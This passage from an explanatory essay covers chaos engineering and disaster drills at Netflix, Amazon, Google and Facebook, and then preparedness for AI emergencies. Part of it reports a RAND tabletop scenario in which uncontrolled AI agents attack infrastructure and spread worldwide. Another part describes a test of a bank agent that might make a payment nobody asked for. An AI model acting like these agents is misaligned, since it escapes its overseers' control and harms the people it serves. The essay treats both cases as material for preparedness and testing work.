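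The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that an experiment with no real effect gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the experiment detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. With the numbers filled in,

n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500.

If each group holds 1% of users, the service needs about 2.35 million active users during the experiment. Netflix has enough customers for this, but most companies do not.

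Now suppose the fault stops every television of one brand from playing anything, and one user in 10,000 owns that brand. Overall success falls from 99.9% to about 99.89%. The difference is a tenth as large as before, and since the formula divides by the square of the difference, each group now needs about 1.65 million users. A group of 23,500 would contain only two or three owners of the television, too few for their failures to stand out from the 23 or so that happen anyway.

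Netflix runs on thousands of types of device, and Basiri and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may miss problems that affect only rare ones. They were reluctant to include more owners of rare devices because that would have exposed a larger share of those owners to harm. Jones mentions that engineers could limit an experiment to one type of device, which helps if they already suspect that type has a problem.

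Services with little traffic have the same problem, and experiments on them are dangerous as well as uninformative because ChAP cannot detect when to stop an experiment. Tucker advised against using the method on these services. As of 2021, Netflix also did not run these experiments on its sign-up services, because it could not yet monitor sign-ups well enough to notice if an experiment was driving new customers away.

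### Noisy counts and checking by hand

Errors are few, so counting them instead of successful starts can reveal failures on rare devices, such as a small group of televisions. But one faulty device that keeps retrying can also produce many errors, and if chance puts it in the experimental group, the experiment appears to have done harm. For this reason, Basiri and colleagues had to substantially raise the error threshold for the automatic stop. In one of Tucker's examples, the error count rose by four for every video start lost, because each device retried and reported every attempt.

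A fault can also stop errors from being counted. In an earlier project at Netflix, described in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (2016), Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues found that some injected faults broke the mechanism devices used to report errors. They decided to treat missing reports as failures because they would rather investigate a false alarm than overlook a real problem.

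False alarms were also a concern with Monocle, because teams would soon ignore a tool that kept raising them. Someone on the chaos team therefore checked each apparent weakness by hand before passing it on. Basiri and colleagues call this work "time-consuming and tedious". It is difficult partly because the harm may appear far from the fault. Tucker describes a service several layers down that returns a fallback. Every service above accepts the fallback and passes it on, until it reaches a television that cannot handle it. The engineers see an error from the television and have to trace it back. Monocle found problems faster than the team could analyse them, and Tucker told Gremlin that this was why they kept turning it off.

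The injection code can also have bugs. Hochstein's slides include an error log from a time when FIT crashed while deciding whether to inject a fault. FIT was part of a library that Netflix's Java services shared, so a bug in FIT could have caused a common-mode failure across the company. A fix could also be slow, since a new version of the library might take many months to reach every service.

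## What do disaster drills find that automated tests do not?

When Netflix runs an automated experiment, the engineers who would fix any problem are at work, and their passwords, phones and graphs all function. A real disaster can also leave engineers unreachable and these tools unusable. Some companies practise for disasters by holding a *game day*, a scheduled exercise in which they stage a serious failure and their staff must respond. Game days have exposed faults that an experiment on a small share of users would not, such as an emergency plan that only one person could find.

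### How Amazon staged a disaster

Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, created GameDay at Amazon in the early 2000s. His official title there was Master of Disaster. Fire crews drill regularly because one exercise does not make anyone competent, and Robbins thought the same was true of people who run computer systems. In 2012 he discussed GameDay with Kripa Krishnan, who ran Google's version, and John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at Etsy, an online marketplace.

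Before an exercise, staff across the company learned in briefings how large the disaster would be, such as the loss of a whole data centre, but not which data centre would be lost or exactly when. They usually had a few months to look for any single part whose loss would stop their service, so they could repair many faults before the exercise started.

Then Robbins's team cut the power to a real facility. For one exercise he invented a fire and wrote a minute-by-minute timetable of the firefighters' response. His team posed as people from the building and phoned Amazon's operations staff with updates. The staff followed their normal emergency procedures. Their monitoring tools should already have warned them, but in some exercises the tools had gone down along with the servers.

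The monitoring tools had depended on that facility all along. This dependency was a latent fault, which Robbins calls a "latent defect". Other defects appear only during recovery. When Robbins later helped other companies with their exercises, he found that some had to install software on 1,000 new servers with a tool that could not handle so many.

After an exercise at Google, Krishnan asked everyone to file a bug report for every broken program or procedure they found. Hundreds of services could produce a thousand reports, which took the organisers a couple of weeks to sort. She said that 80% to 85% of the problems then needed little further effort from the organisers, because the right team had the right information. A later exercise then repeats the failure to check the repair. Google had recently repeated some failures that had caused serious trouble two or three years earlier, and staff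 now resolved them easily.

A review also depends on people admitting what they did. When an engineer at Etsy ran a command that took down the site, Allspaw's team would describe the situation to another engineer and ask what he would have done. The second engineer almost always said he would have run the same command, so firing the first would not have fixed the problem. Krishnan found that departments where earlier outages had led to a search for someone to blame were more reluctant to join Google's exercises. These departments probably need the practice most, because people who expect punishment are likely to hide faults.

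### Google's earthquake

Google's disaster drill programme is called Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, the company's reliability engineers started the programme in 2006 with role-playing exercises. By 2012 it was an annual event that ran day and night for three or four days. Staff knew in advance which week or month it would take place, but not the hour it would start.

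*Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes how Google's disaster drills grew. At first each team tested only its own service. Later the organisers took down the main servers that stored Google's source code and found several important functions that depended on them and had no copy elsewhere. Once teams had fixed those, the organisers simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by shutting down a data centre there that ran many of Google's internal systems.

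Some teams tried to keep going by moving their services to the workstations in their offices. But a real earthquake would also have hit Google's headquarters in nearby Mountain View, so the organisers disconnected the headquarters, and those services failed too. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login system in ways few people had expected. Most teams were locked out of their workstations, and the engineers all went to dinner at once, which overwhelmed the cafés.

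With Mountain View cut off, offices elsewhere had to answer emergency alerts around the clock. Some had all the necessary expertise but received no alerts, because redirecting alerts to them required a system that the earthquake had taken down. The software that tracked internal approvals switched successfully to another site, but all the critical approvers were in Mountain View, and nobody else could change the list of approvers.

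Google also had a written plan for an emergency conference call. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers discovered that the line could hold only 40. On another call, someone put the line on hold, which played music to everyone else, and the organisers had no way to remove that caller.

In another exercise, a Google data centre had to run on its generators for a long time and needed a large amount of diesel. The people who normally approved such purchases were at headquarters and could not be reached. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the data centre's staff did not know where to find it. One employee offered to put the six-digit bill on his own credit card.

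Each of these arrangements might well have passed a test on its own. The approvals software worked, the spending procedure existed, and staff could presumably redirect alerts on an ordinary day. But each depended on people and systems that the same disaster would remove. An experiment that compares video starts between two groups of customers would miss this kind of fault, because it does not affect customers until somebody tries to recover from a disaster.

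Disaster drills can also find problems that take days to appear. Netflix's experiments usually lasted an hour or less, too short for diesel to run out or staff to become exhausted. Krishnan said that staff showed signs of exhaustion by the 72nd hour of a drill, and that this was part of the test, since in a real emergency they might have nobody to hand over to.

Google's drills also found purely technical faults. When the company took down a network in São Paulo, its links in Mexico failed too, because of a dependency that nobody had known about. In another drill, staff turned off a data centre and many of its machines would not come back online. Engineers took a night and a day to work out that the centre had run out of the temporary addresses that machines need to join the network. Automated tests could check for such a shortage, but only after someone has thought of it.

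### Rules and costs

DiRT's organisers prevent key staff, experts and leaders from helping. An expert who knows a procedure by heart can repair a service without opening the instructions, and so miss any errors in them. Sometimes the organisers made an entire team unreachable for 72 hours so that others had to work without it.

If a team already knows its service would not survive a test, it can declare that the service has failed, and the organisers will leave it running. This exemption protects customers, but any other faults in the service stay hidden until the team repairs the known one and takes the test. Teams cannot skip the test by declaring a pass.

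Engineers from several departments review every test beforehand, and each test needs a plan for undoing it. During the drill, technical experts in a command centre monitor all the tests and can reverse any that go wrong. The organisers may first run an untried test in an isolated copy of the system.

Google's DiRT drills have caused accidental outages and in some cases lost the company revenue. They also occupy hundreds of engineers and operations staff for several days. One drill shut down the building that housed Google's paging system, so alerts piled up without reaching anyone. When the organisers reversed the test, thousands of alerts arrived at once, and nobody could tell which were real and which came from the drill.

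Google did not publish DiRT's total cost or an estimate of the outages it had prevented. Most of the evidence for game days comes from the people who ran them, and none of them compared their company with a similar one that held no drills. Their individual findings, such as a phone line that held 40 people when 100 needed it, are more convincing than any general claim that drills make a company reliable.

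### When a drill can become automatic

Facebook's drills show that part of this work can be automated. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy hit the eastern United States. It missed Facebook's data centres in North Carolina and Virginia but alarmed the company's engineering leaders. According to SiliconANGLE (2016), Facebook responded with Project Storm, a group of about two dozen technical leaders who organised drills for the loss of whole data centre regions. In 2014, Facebook switched off an entire data centre for a day. Jay Parikh, then the head of engineering, said this cut off "tens of megawatts of power" (Data Center Knowledge, *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency*, 2014).

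Facebook then built a program named Maelstrom to move users' requests out of a failing data centre. *Maelstrom* (2018), by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, explains that the first tests involved only the web servers and took more than ten hours, with many interruptions as engineers discovered dependencies or triggered failures. Engineers recorded each dependency in Maelstrom so that it would move services in the right order. Eventually it could move all users' requests out of any data centre in under 40 minutes, and Facebook ran several such tests a week without expecting users to notice.

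The company still held a larger "storm" every quarter. The weekly tests only moved requests away from the data centre, whereas a storm also stopped data copying and cut the data centre off from the rest of the network. Drills are therefore most useful for failures that nobody yet understands well enough to test automatically. Krishnan likewise advises companies to test routine failures continuously and save large drills for complicated ones.

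Facebook, now called Meta, has since made its storm drills harsher. Meta (2026) reported that it now cuts power to whole regions without preparing them first, including regions that run AI workloads. Engineers first tried this on new regions that were not yet in use, then on the smallest live ones. They worried most about restarting a region, because the programs that start all the others might need something that had not started yet.

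Facebook (2021) wrote that its storm drills had prepared it well to restart its services after a network failure took them down in October 2021. Staff feared that turning everything on at once would overload the electrical systems and cause new crashes.

### Talking through an AI emergency

Most published exercises about AI emergencies are tabletop exercises, in which people discuss an imaginary crisis without switching anything off. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise with officials from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that it helped the agency and the companies learn whom to contact about an AI incident. CISA has since held a second exercise and planned to use the lessons in a written guide, according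 to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

The most detailed results come from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The players, including current and former government officials, took the roles of the president's senior security advisers. They first heard that an unexplained cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

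The players struggled first because the right response depended on who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it, but if the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to contain them, and they could hardly do both. In every run, they wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the US government was poorly equipped to do so. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and they said the country had no worked-out plan for tracking and shutting down compromised systems.

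These are the opinions of a few dozen people about an invented crisis. The exercise is good evidence that officials who might have to respond did not know of a plan, much as the Google staff could not find the spending procedure. It is weak evidence of how long a shutdown would take or whether it would work.

Tom Limoncelli, a Google engineer, illustrated the difference in a fictionalised account of a DiRT exercise. A colleague phones and asks him to pretend that he must restore a database from its backup. He finds the instructions at once, which would have been enough to pass if the exercise were only a discussion. Then she asks him to actually restore a copy. He discovers that the instructions leave out details that one of the commands needs, and that the database has outgrown the disk space set aside for restoring it.

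AI companies hold exercises too but have published little about them. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of possible scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Curi also reports that the industry's planning for a catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. In October 2026, Japan's finance minister announced that the G7 countries planned to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, but officials had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

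Other companies seem to be no further ahead. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on such matters, writes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have tested plans for cyberattacks, but not many have updated them for AI incidents. This is his opinion, and he gives no survey figures.

### Losing or replacing the model

The simplest AI emergency to stage is an outage at the company that supplies the model, and real outages happen often enough to base drills on. Ookla, which collects users' reports of outages, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Part of the rise may reflect growth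 in users, since Ookla compared each day with a median for the whole period.

A company's plan to switch to a second AI supplier can fail if both suppliers have trouble at once. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble at the same time, so programmers who relied on one could not simply move to another. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the disruption at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at just under three hours. None of the three suppliers published a cause, so their customers cannot tell whether the problems had a shared cause (a common-mode failure) or happened together by coincidence.

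A useful drill would therefore block the first supplier, let staff switch to the second, and then block that one too. Blocking the first would show whether the account with the second still works and allows enough requests. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests a minute and the spare account permits 100. A test that sends a few requests would pass, but after a real switch, nine in ten requests would go unanswered. Blocking the second supplier would show whether anyone can still do the work by hand.

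AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, a guide for companies that run AI agents, recommends injecting faults at least once a month and holding a game day every quarter. Before each test, engineers should write down which fallback ought to take over, how much worse the service may get and how long recovery may take. AWS reports no results from companies that have followed this advice. In June 2026, participants in "AI Interrupted", an online exercise for several industries, practised for disruptions to work that depends on AI. GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series* advertised it as a way to expose "failure paths in AI workflows", but the organisers do not appear to have published any findings.

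Companies also need to practise rollbacks, which means returning to an earlier version when a new one causes problems. Rolling back an AI agent can be harder than reinstalling an ordinary program, because engineers may have rewritten the agent's instructions to suit the new model, and the new model may have saved notes that the old one would process differently. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old model. Organisers could order a return to last month's model without warning, and time how long the team takes to get acceptable answers on a fixed set of tasks. No company seems to have published the results of such a drill.

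### Stopping agents halfway through a task

By late 2026, politicians were proposing to require AI companies to be able to shut down their systems in an emergency. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes several bills in the US Congress, including an AI Kill Switch Act, which would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage.

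*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes many points at which an AI system could be shut down. Somebody could block one network address, withdraw one customer's access to a model, disconnect a chip or cut off a whole data centre. The organisation able to do this may not be the one that developed the model. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the trouble is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, whom to call and how to check that it worked. A drill could time each of these steps, but the paper reports no drills.

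While preparing for sudden power losses, Meta's engineers found a fault in Twine, a program that starts and stops Meta's other programs. When Twine sent a signal to shut services down, the signal also shut down parts of Twine itself. Some services never received the signal, so they kept running and Twine could no longer stop them. Meta fixed this by letting those parts of Twine ignore shutdown signals related to power. Any system for stopping AI agents could have the same fault if the order to stop also turns off something the system relies on.

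Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Suppose an agent handles refunds by sending the money and then marking the order as refunded. If somebody stops it between the two steps, the customer has the money but the order is not marked, and the agent may pay again when it restarts. With 300 refunds in progress, staff need a way to find every order that was refunded but not marked.

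A realistic drill would use test accounts and give the order at a busy moment. Organisers would measure the time from the order to the last tool call, then ask staff to list the unfinished tasks without the agent's help. Organisers could compare that list with their own record. They could also make the usual manager unreachable, to see whether anyone else knows how to give the order and has the authority. Published results for such drills are hard to find. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue for emergency protocols in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, but the paper offers guidance and does not report a test.

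### Planting mistakes for people to catch

An agent can also keep working while producing wrong answers that look right. Many companies rely on staff to catch these, and the obvious way to test the staff is to plant mistakes. Krishnan told Network Computing's *Google Vs. Zombies* that her team at Google sometimes did something similar, having someone put corrupt data into a system to see how long people took to find the problem. In a Facebook security drill summarised by Mangalindan (2013) in *Today in Tech*, staff investigated a suspicious script that had somehow evaded a rule requiring two developers to handle all code.

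The idea is much older than either company. SAGE, an American air-defence system of the Cold War, showed its operators false radar targets. Gerald Weinberg explained in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, written around 1970, that people who spend eight hours watching a screen for very rare events need some artificial ones to stay attentive. Because the false targets were planted, the system could also measure how many each operator caught. Weinberg suggested planting errors in programs to test programmers in the same way. Airports now use the method on security staff, with X-ray machines that add images of weapons to pictures of real bags.

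Planted mistakes also allow an estimate of how many real ones get through. Suppose supervisors alter 40 of an agent's 2,000 replies, and the reviewers catch 30 of the 40, or 75%. The reviewers also catch 15 mistakes that the agent made by itself. If they catch real mistakes at the same rate, then

real mistakes in total ≈ 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20,

so about five got past them. The sample is small, and the reviewers' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. That alone puts the total between 17 and 25.

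The larger uncertainty is that planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. A refund changed from £40 to £400, for example, is easy to spot. If reviewers catch the agent's own mistakes only half as often as the planted ones, the total is 15 ÷ 0.375 = 40 mistakes, and they missed 25 instead of five. Reviewers may also do better in the test than in normal work, because planted mistakes keep them more alert. Supervisors also need a reliable way to stop altered replies that reviewers miss from reaching customers, much as Google's command centre must be able to reverse a test.

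Experiments suggest that the reviewers need testing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) offered 44 doctors in Pakistan a language model's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI. Doctors might be more careful with real patients, or more hurried.

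People may also lose the skill they need to catch a mistake or take over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall.

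A company could test its staff more rigorously by having them handle a random sample of cases without AI and comparing the results with those from before it adopted the AI. Doing this regularly would also keep staff in practice for when the AI is unavailable.

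## How do engineers choose which faults to inject?

No company can test every possible failure, so engineers have to choose which ones to test. Chaos Monkey picked servers at random, which was enough to find services that could not survive losing a single server. But a system with spare parts often fails only when two or more things break together, such as a cache and the database behind it, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The table shows the number of combinations for a system of 100 parts and the time needed to test them all at one experiment a minute.

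| Parts failing together | Combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | under 2 hours |
| 2 | 4,950 | 3.4 days |
| 3 | 161,700 | 112 days |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 7.5 years |
| 7 | about 16 billion | about 30,000 years |
| Any number | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ | about 10²⁴ years |

If each part can crash, slow down or return errors, every set of four can fail in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways, which makes about 318 million experiments.

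Timing adds still more possible experiments. If a payment service fails before charging a card, the shop can safely try again, but if it charges the card and its reply is then lost, trying again may charge the customer twice. In *SequenceFI*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) count the possibilities for one request in Train Ticket, a booking system that researchers use for tests. The request makes 25 calls. Each call has four observable events, because one service sends a message, another receives it, and the reply is also sent and received, so the request has 100 events in total. There are 161,700 ways to choose three of those events, so an experimenter who wants to break one call after three particular events have happened can choose from 25 × 161,700, or about four million, experiments, each with a single fault.

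Their tool records a normal run and works out which earlier events mark the moment to inject the fault. In nine test scenarios, it needed one attempt on average to hit that moment. The researchers defined the scenarios themselves, so the result is better evidence that the tool can hit a chosen moment than that it can find dangerous moments nobody has thought of.

Most companies have chosen faults at random or relied on their engineers' hunches. Alvaro and colleagues point out that random choice wastes time on harmless faults and rarely finds a dangerous combination, while hunches require an expert for every part of the system. Netflix's Monocle turned some of those hunches into a ranking, but Hochstein says the team's rules of thumb limited what its experiments could cover.

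### Learning from past failures

Engineers can use records of past failures to choose which faults to inject. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious failures from the bug reports of five widely used programs. These programs store or process data on many machines, and they include Cassandra, the database Netflix used. Two people examined each failure separately, and the team reproduced 73 of them.

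In 48 cases, most or all users lost access or data. In 44 of those, one part of the program had correctly reported a recoverable error, but the code meant to handle it made things worse. For example, in a program called MapReduce, the code meant to handle a restart of the resource manager contained only a log message and the comment "TODO". When the manager restarted, jobs hung, and one user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to clear them.

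Many of these mistakes were easy to find. In 35% of the 48 catastrophic failures, the error-handling code had an obvious defect, such as doing nothing at all. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed the problem. The researchers therefore recommend starting from the error-handling code and working out how to trigger it, instead of injecting random faults and hoping to reach it. Engineers who do this do not have to guess the original causes, which were varied.

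Yuan and colleagues also found that three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98% of the 198 failures. This does not necessarily contradict Netflix's view that engineers must experiment on the full live system, because reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding a new one. More than three-quarters of the failures needed at least two events, such as starting a service and then writing a file, and the order mattered in 88% of those. The sample also came from software bug reports, which leave out many failures caused by wrong settings. The developers had already used error-injection tests, so the sample shows what those tests missed but not how much they caught.

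### Working backwards from a success

Engineers can also start with a request that succeeded and work out which faults could have made it fail. Peter Alvaro and colleagues introduced this method in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015). The "lineage" of a result is the record of the steps and data that produced it.

Alvaro and Andrus, in *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, a set of slides, give the example of a client that saves some data on two servers, A and B. The client broadcasts the data to both servers twice. The record of a successful run shows four ways in which the data could have survived:

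- on server A, from broadcast 1
- on server A, from broadcast 2
- on server B, from broadcast 1
- on server B, from broadcast 2

To lose the data, faults must block all four routes, and a route is blocked if either its server or its broadcast fails. Writing A, B, 1 and 2 for the failure of each part, the data is lost only if

(A or 1) and (A or 2) and (B or 1) and (B or 2).

Both conditions that mention A hold if A fails, or if both broadcasts fail. The same goes for B. The formula therefore simplifies to

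(A and B) or (1 and 2).

Four parts can fail in 15 different combinations, but only two are worth trying: both servers, or both broadcasts. Any single failure leaves a route open. Losing one server and one broadcast does too. For example, if server A and broadcast 1 fail, server B still gets the data from broadcast 2. Any set of three or four faults contains one of the two pairs worth trying. For larger systems, a program called a SAT solver finds the smallest sets that satisfy the formula.

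The tool then injects one of these sets. If the data disappears, the tool has found a way to break the system. If the data survives, there must be another route that the first record did not show, and adding that route to the formula narrows the search. For example, if the client had kept a copy on its own disk, D, the tool would add "and D" to the formula, and the sets to try would become {A, B, D} and {1, 2, D}.

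The 2015 paper tests a prototype called Molly on 14 systems designed to tolerate faults. Molly found critical bugs in seven. For the other seven, it showed that no permitted combination of faults could break the stated rules in runs up to a certain length. In many cases, Molly needed about a tenth as many runs as random injection.

Such a guarantee covers only the faults the experimenter allows. In one well-known broadcast method, each machine that receives a message forwards it to all the others. This works if machines can crash but messages always arrive. When the researchers also allowed messages to get lost, Molly immediately found a way to break it.

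### The trial at Netflix

Molly could test only programs written in a special research language, so Alvaro and colleagues adapted the method for Netflix. They used the company's records of which services took part in each request. These records did not show fallbacks that had never run, so the adapted tool had to discover them by experiment.

When a customer opens Netflix, a request called App Boot loads the first list of films. It involves about 100 services. In one experiment, the tool disabled a cache that held the finished list. The customer saw no error, because several other services rebuilt the list. From then on, whenever the tool disabled that cache, it also disabled one of those services.

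The method also requires running the same request again with different faults. Netflix could not do this, because its services changed constantly and repeating a request might alter a customer's data. The researchers instead treated requests that used the same set of services as repeats of the same request, and trained a program to predict which set a new request would use. They used reports from customers' devices to judge whether a request had succeeded, because servers often returned a success code even when the customer saw an error. They counted an experiment as finding a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed.

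In just under 200 experiments on App Boot, the tool found 11 critical failures that could stop customers watching, several of which required a combination of faults. Alvaro and colleagues compare this with the 2¹⁰⁰ experiments an exhaustive search would need, which nobody would attempt. They don't report how many of the 11 failures a Netflix engineer would have found with 200 experiments, which would be a more useful comparison. Still, 200 experiments would cover only about 4% of the possible pairs of 100 services, so finding several combinations was a good result.

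Working backwards can still leave too many experiments. If a request has four separate routes to success, each with 30 calls, a failure set must include one call from every route, which gives 30⁴ = 810,000 sets. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *FastFI* that a standard solver needed nearly two days for a request of this size. They cut the total time for fault injection by 76% on average in four test systems by using a solver designed for this kind of problem and adjusting the limit on the number of faults as results came in. However, a faster solver does not make the experiments safer for customers. Alvaro and colleagues hoped to use records of how often parts break to test the most likely sets first.

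### Testing where programs meet the outside world

Some tools inject faults where a program reads or writes a disk or uses the network. Gunawi, Do and colleagues built one such tool, FATE, which they describe in *FATE and DESTINI*. At each of these points, FATE can inject six kinds of fault, including a crash, a corrupted disk and a broken network link. It gives each fault an identifier based on the line of code, the machine and the type of message, to track which ones it has tried. It tries dissimilar combinations of faults first, which explored different recovery behaviour about ten times as fast as trying every combination in turn.

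Besides triggering the recovery code, the tester needs to know what it should do. The researchers wrote 74 rules for correct recovery, most of them about five lines long, in a companion system called DESTINI. They illustrate the need for these rules with a fault in HDFS, a program that keeps several copies of each piece of data and normally spreads them over more than one rack of servers. If the network cuts off one rack, HDFS correctly puts all the copies on a rack it can still reach. But after the network recovers, HDFS checks only the number of copies, not their locations, so they all stay on one rack. If that rack later fails, nobody can reach the data. Nothing crashes when the copies end up together, so a test that detects only crashes would miss this latent fault.

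The researchers explored more than 40,000 failure scenarios, found 16 new bugs and reproduced 51 old ones. Running roughly 2,500 scenarios to find each new bug is reasonable on test machines but not on systems serving paying customers.

Jepsen, a set of tests for databases, tests a database as a whole without examining its internals. Alvaro and Tymon describe the process in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*. The tester reads the documentation to learn what the database guarantees, then runs programs that read and write data while machines crash or the network splits into groups that cannot communicate. Afterwards, the tester checks the history of reads and writes for contradictions. For example, if the database confirmed a change from 4 to 5 and a later read returned 4 with no other change in between, the database may have violated a guarantee.

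Unlike FATE, Jepsen doesn't need the database's source code, but a person still has to choose which machines to crash and when to split the network. As far as Alvaro and Tymon knew, Jepsen's inventor, Kyle Kingsbury, had found every bug reported with it up to that time. One was in Kafka, a program that stores streams of messages. Lineage-driven fault injection later found the same bug automatically.

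### Starting from the harm

Engineers can also begin with the outcomes they most want to prevent. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of examining how a system could cause harm even if no part of it breaks. *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (Niño, 2026) combines STPA with chaos experiments in a method called Fragere, for use by Google's consultants.

Engineers first list unacceptable losses and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing which parts of the system send commands, which parts carry them out and what information comes back. Finally, they look for ways a command could be dangerous, such as coming at the wrong time, and design an experiment for each.

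Niño applies this to an AI agent that talks to a bank's customers. One danger is that the agent makes a payment nobody asked for. In the test, a customer says that if she saves $500 this month, she will buy a $2,000 laptop. The agent fails if it buys the laptop instead of treating this as a remark. A search through combinations of broken parts would never produce this test, because no part of the system is broken. The test is also not fault injection in the usual sense, because the experimenter changes only what the customer says.

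Another test delays calls to the bank's computers by five seconds while many customers are using the agent. The test passes if everything works well in both the agent's logs and the bank's systems, which is too vague for an automatic check. Niño counts the test as failed if the customer sees a timeout and the bank has not processed the payment. A payment that went through despite the timeout could be worse, because the customer might pay again. A precise test would check for both outcomes.

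STPA can draw engineers' attention to rare but serious events that a traffic-based ranking, like Monocle's, would put last. But it depends on people foreseeing the harm. Niño does not report how many faults the method found, so there is not yet good evidence that it leads to better experiments than an experienced engineer would choose without it.

### Letting language models design the experiments

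Language models can now do much of the work that used to require an expert. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) introduces ChaosEater, a system for services that run on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is software that starts programs on a group of machines and can restart them when they fail.

ChaosEater divides the work among several AI agents. Some read the service's configuration files, decide what its steady state should be and write short programs to check it. Others invent an emergency, such as a rush of shoppers on Black Friday, and choose faults to imitate it. ChaosEater then runs the experiment. If a check fails, an agent changes the configuration files and ChaosEater runs the experiment again, repeating this until all the checks pass.

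The researchers tested it on two services, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They gave each service a weakness on purpose:

| | Small web server | Sock Shop, a demonstration online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 2 | 29 |
| Planted weakness | Never restarts after a crash | Only one copy of the front end |
| Runs that fixed it | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average time | 11 minutes | 25 minutes |
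| Average cost | $0.21 | $0.84 |

Two engineers and three language models also rated one run for each service, and all gave every stage at least three out of five.

This shows that a model can carry out the whole procedure cheaply. It is weak evidence that the procedure finds hidden faults, because a careful reader could have spotted both weaknesses in the configuration files without breaking anything. The same system also wrote the checks, made the repairs and judged whether the repairs worked, so an overly lenient check could have let a bad repair through. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o and would probably handle harder cases, but they would still need an independent check. Kikuta and colleagues advised against using ChaosEater on live services because it could not adequately limit the blast radius.

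Later work checks more carefully that a fault has had an effect. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), agents create faults on Kubernetes to test other agents that diagnose problems. One agent, based on Gemini 3 Pro, writes a plan listing the faults and the conditions they should cause. Another restores the system to a clean state before each attempt. The agents then confirm that the fault took effect, because Kubernetes may repair the damage before anyone sees it.

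Models can also write the faults. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, trained two models on 5,007 real bugs from Python programs and used them to add bugs to OpenStack, a program for running cloud services. They compared the results with those of ProFIPy, a tool that makes changes from a fixed list, such as deleting a function call. To judge each outcome, they checked that the altered code had run, examined OpenStack's replies and error logs, and tested whether the virtual machines and disks it created worked.

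On the 37 functions that ProFIPy and both models altered, ProFIPy's bugs caused a visible or measurable failure in 19 cases, compared with 18 and 22 for the models. The kinds of failure differed more. On 20 functions in OpenStack's computing service, the models' bugs stopped a service from starting in six and five cases, while ProFIPy's did so in one. ProFIPy's bugs caused seven silent failures, in which OpenStack reported success but had created something unusable, and the models' bugs caused two and four. The numbers are small, but a company using only the models seems likely to get fewer tests of whether its monitoring detects a wrong result.

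### What each method takes for granted

The methods require different things of the people who use them:

| Starting point | What engineers need |
|---|---|
| Past failures | Good records, and future failures that resemble old ones |
| A successful request | A complete enough record, a way to repeat the request, and a reliable test of success |
| Disk and network operations | Access to the code or to the points where programs communicate, and written rules for correct behaviour |
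| Possible harms | People who can foresee the harms and know how the system's parts control one another |
| A language model's proposals | A safe copy of the system, and a check that the model did not write |

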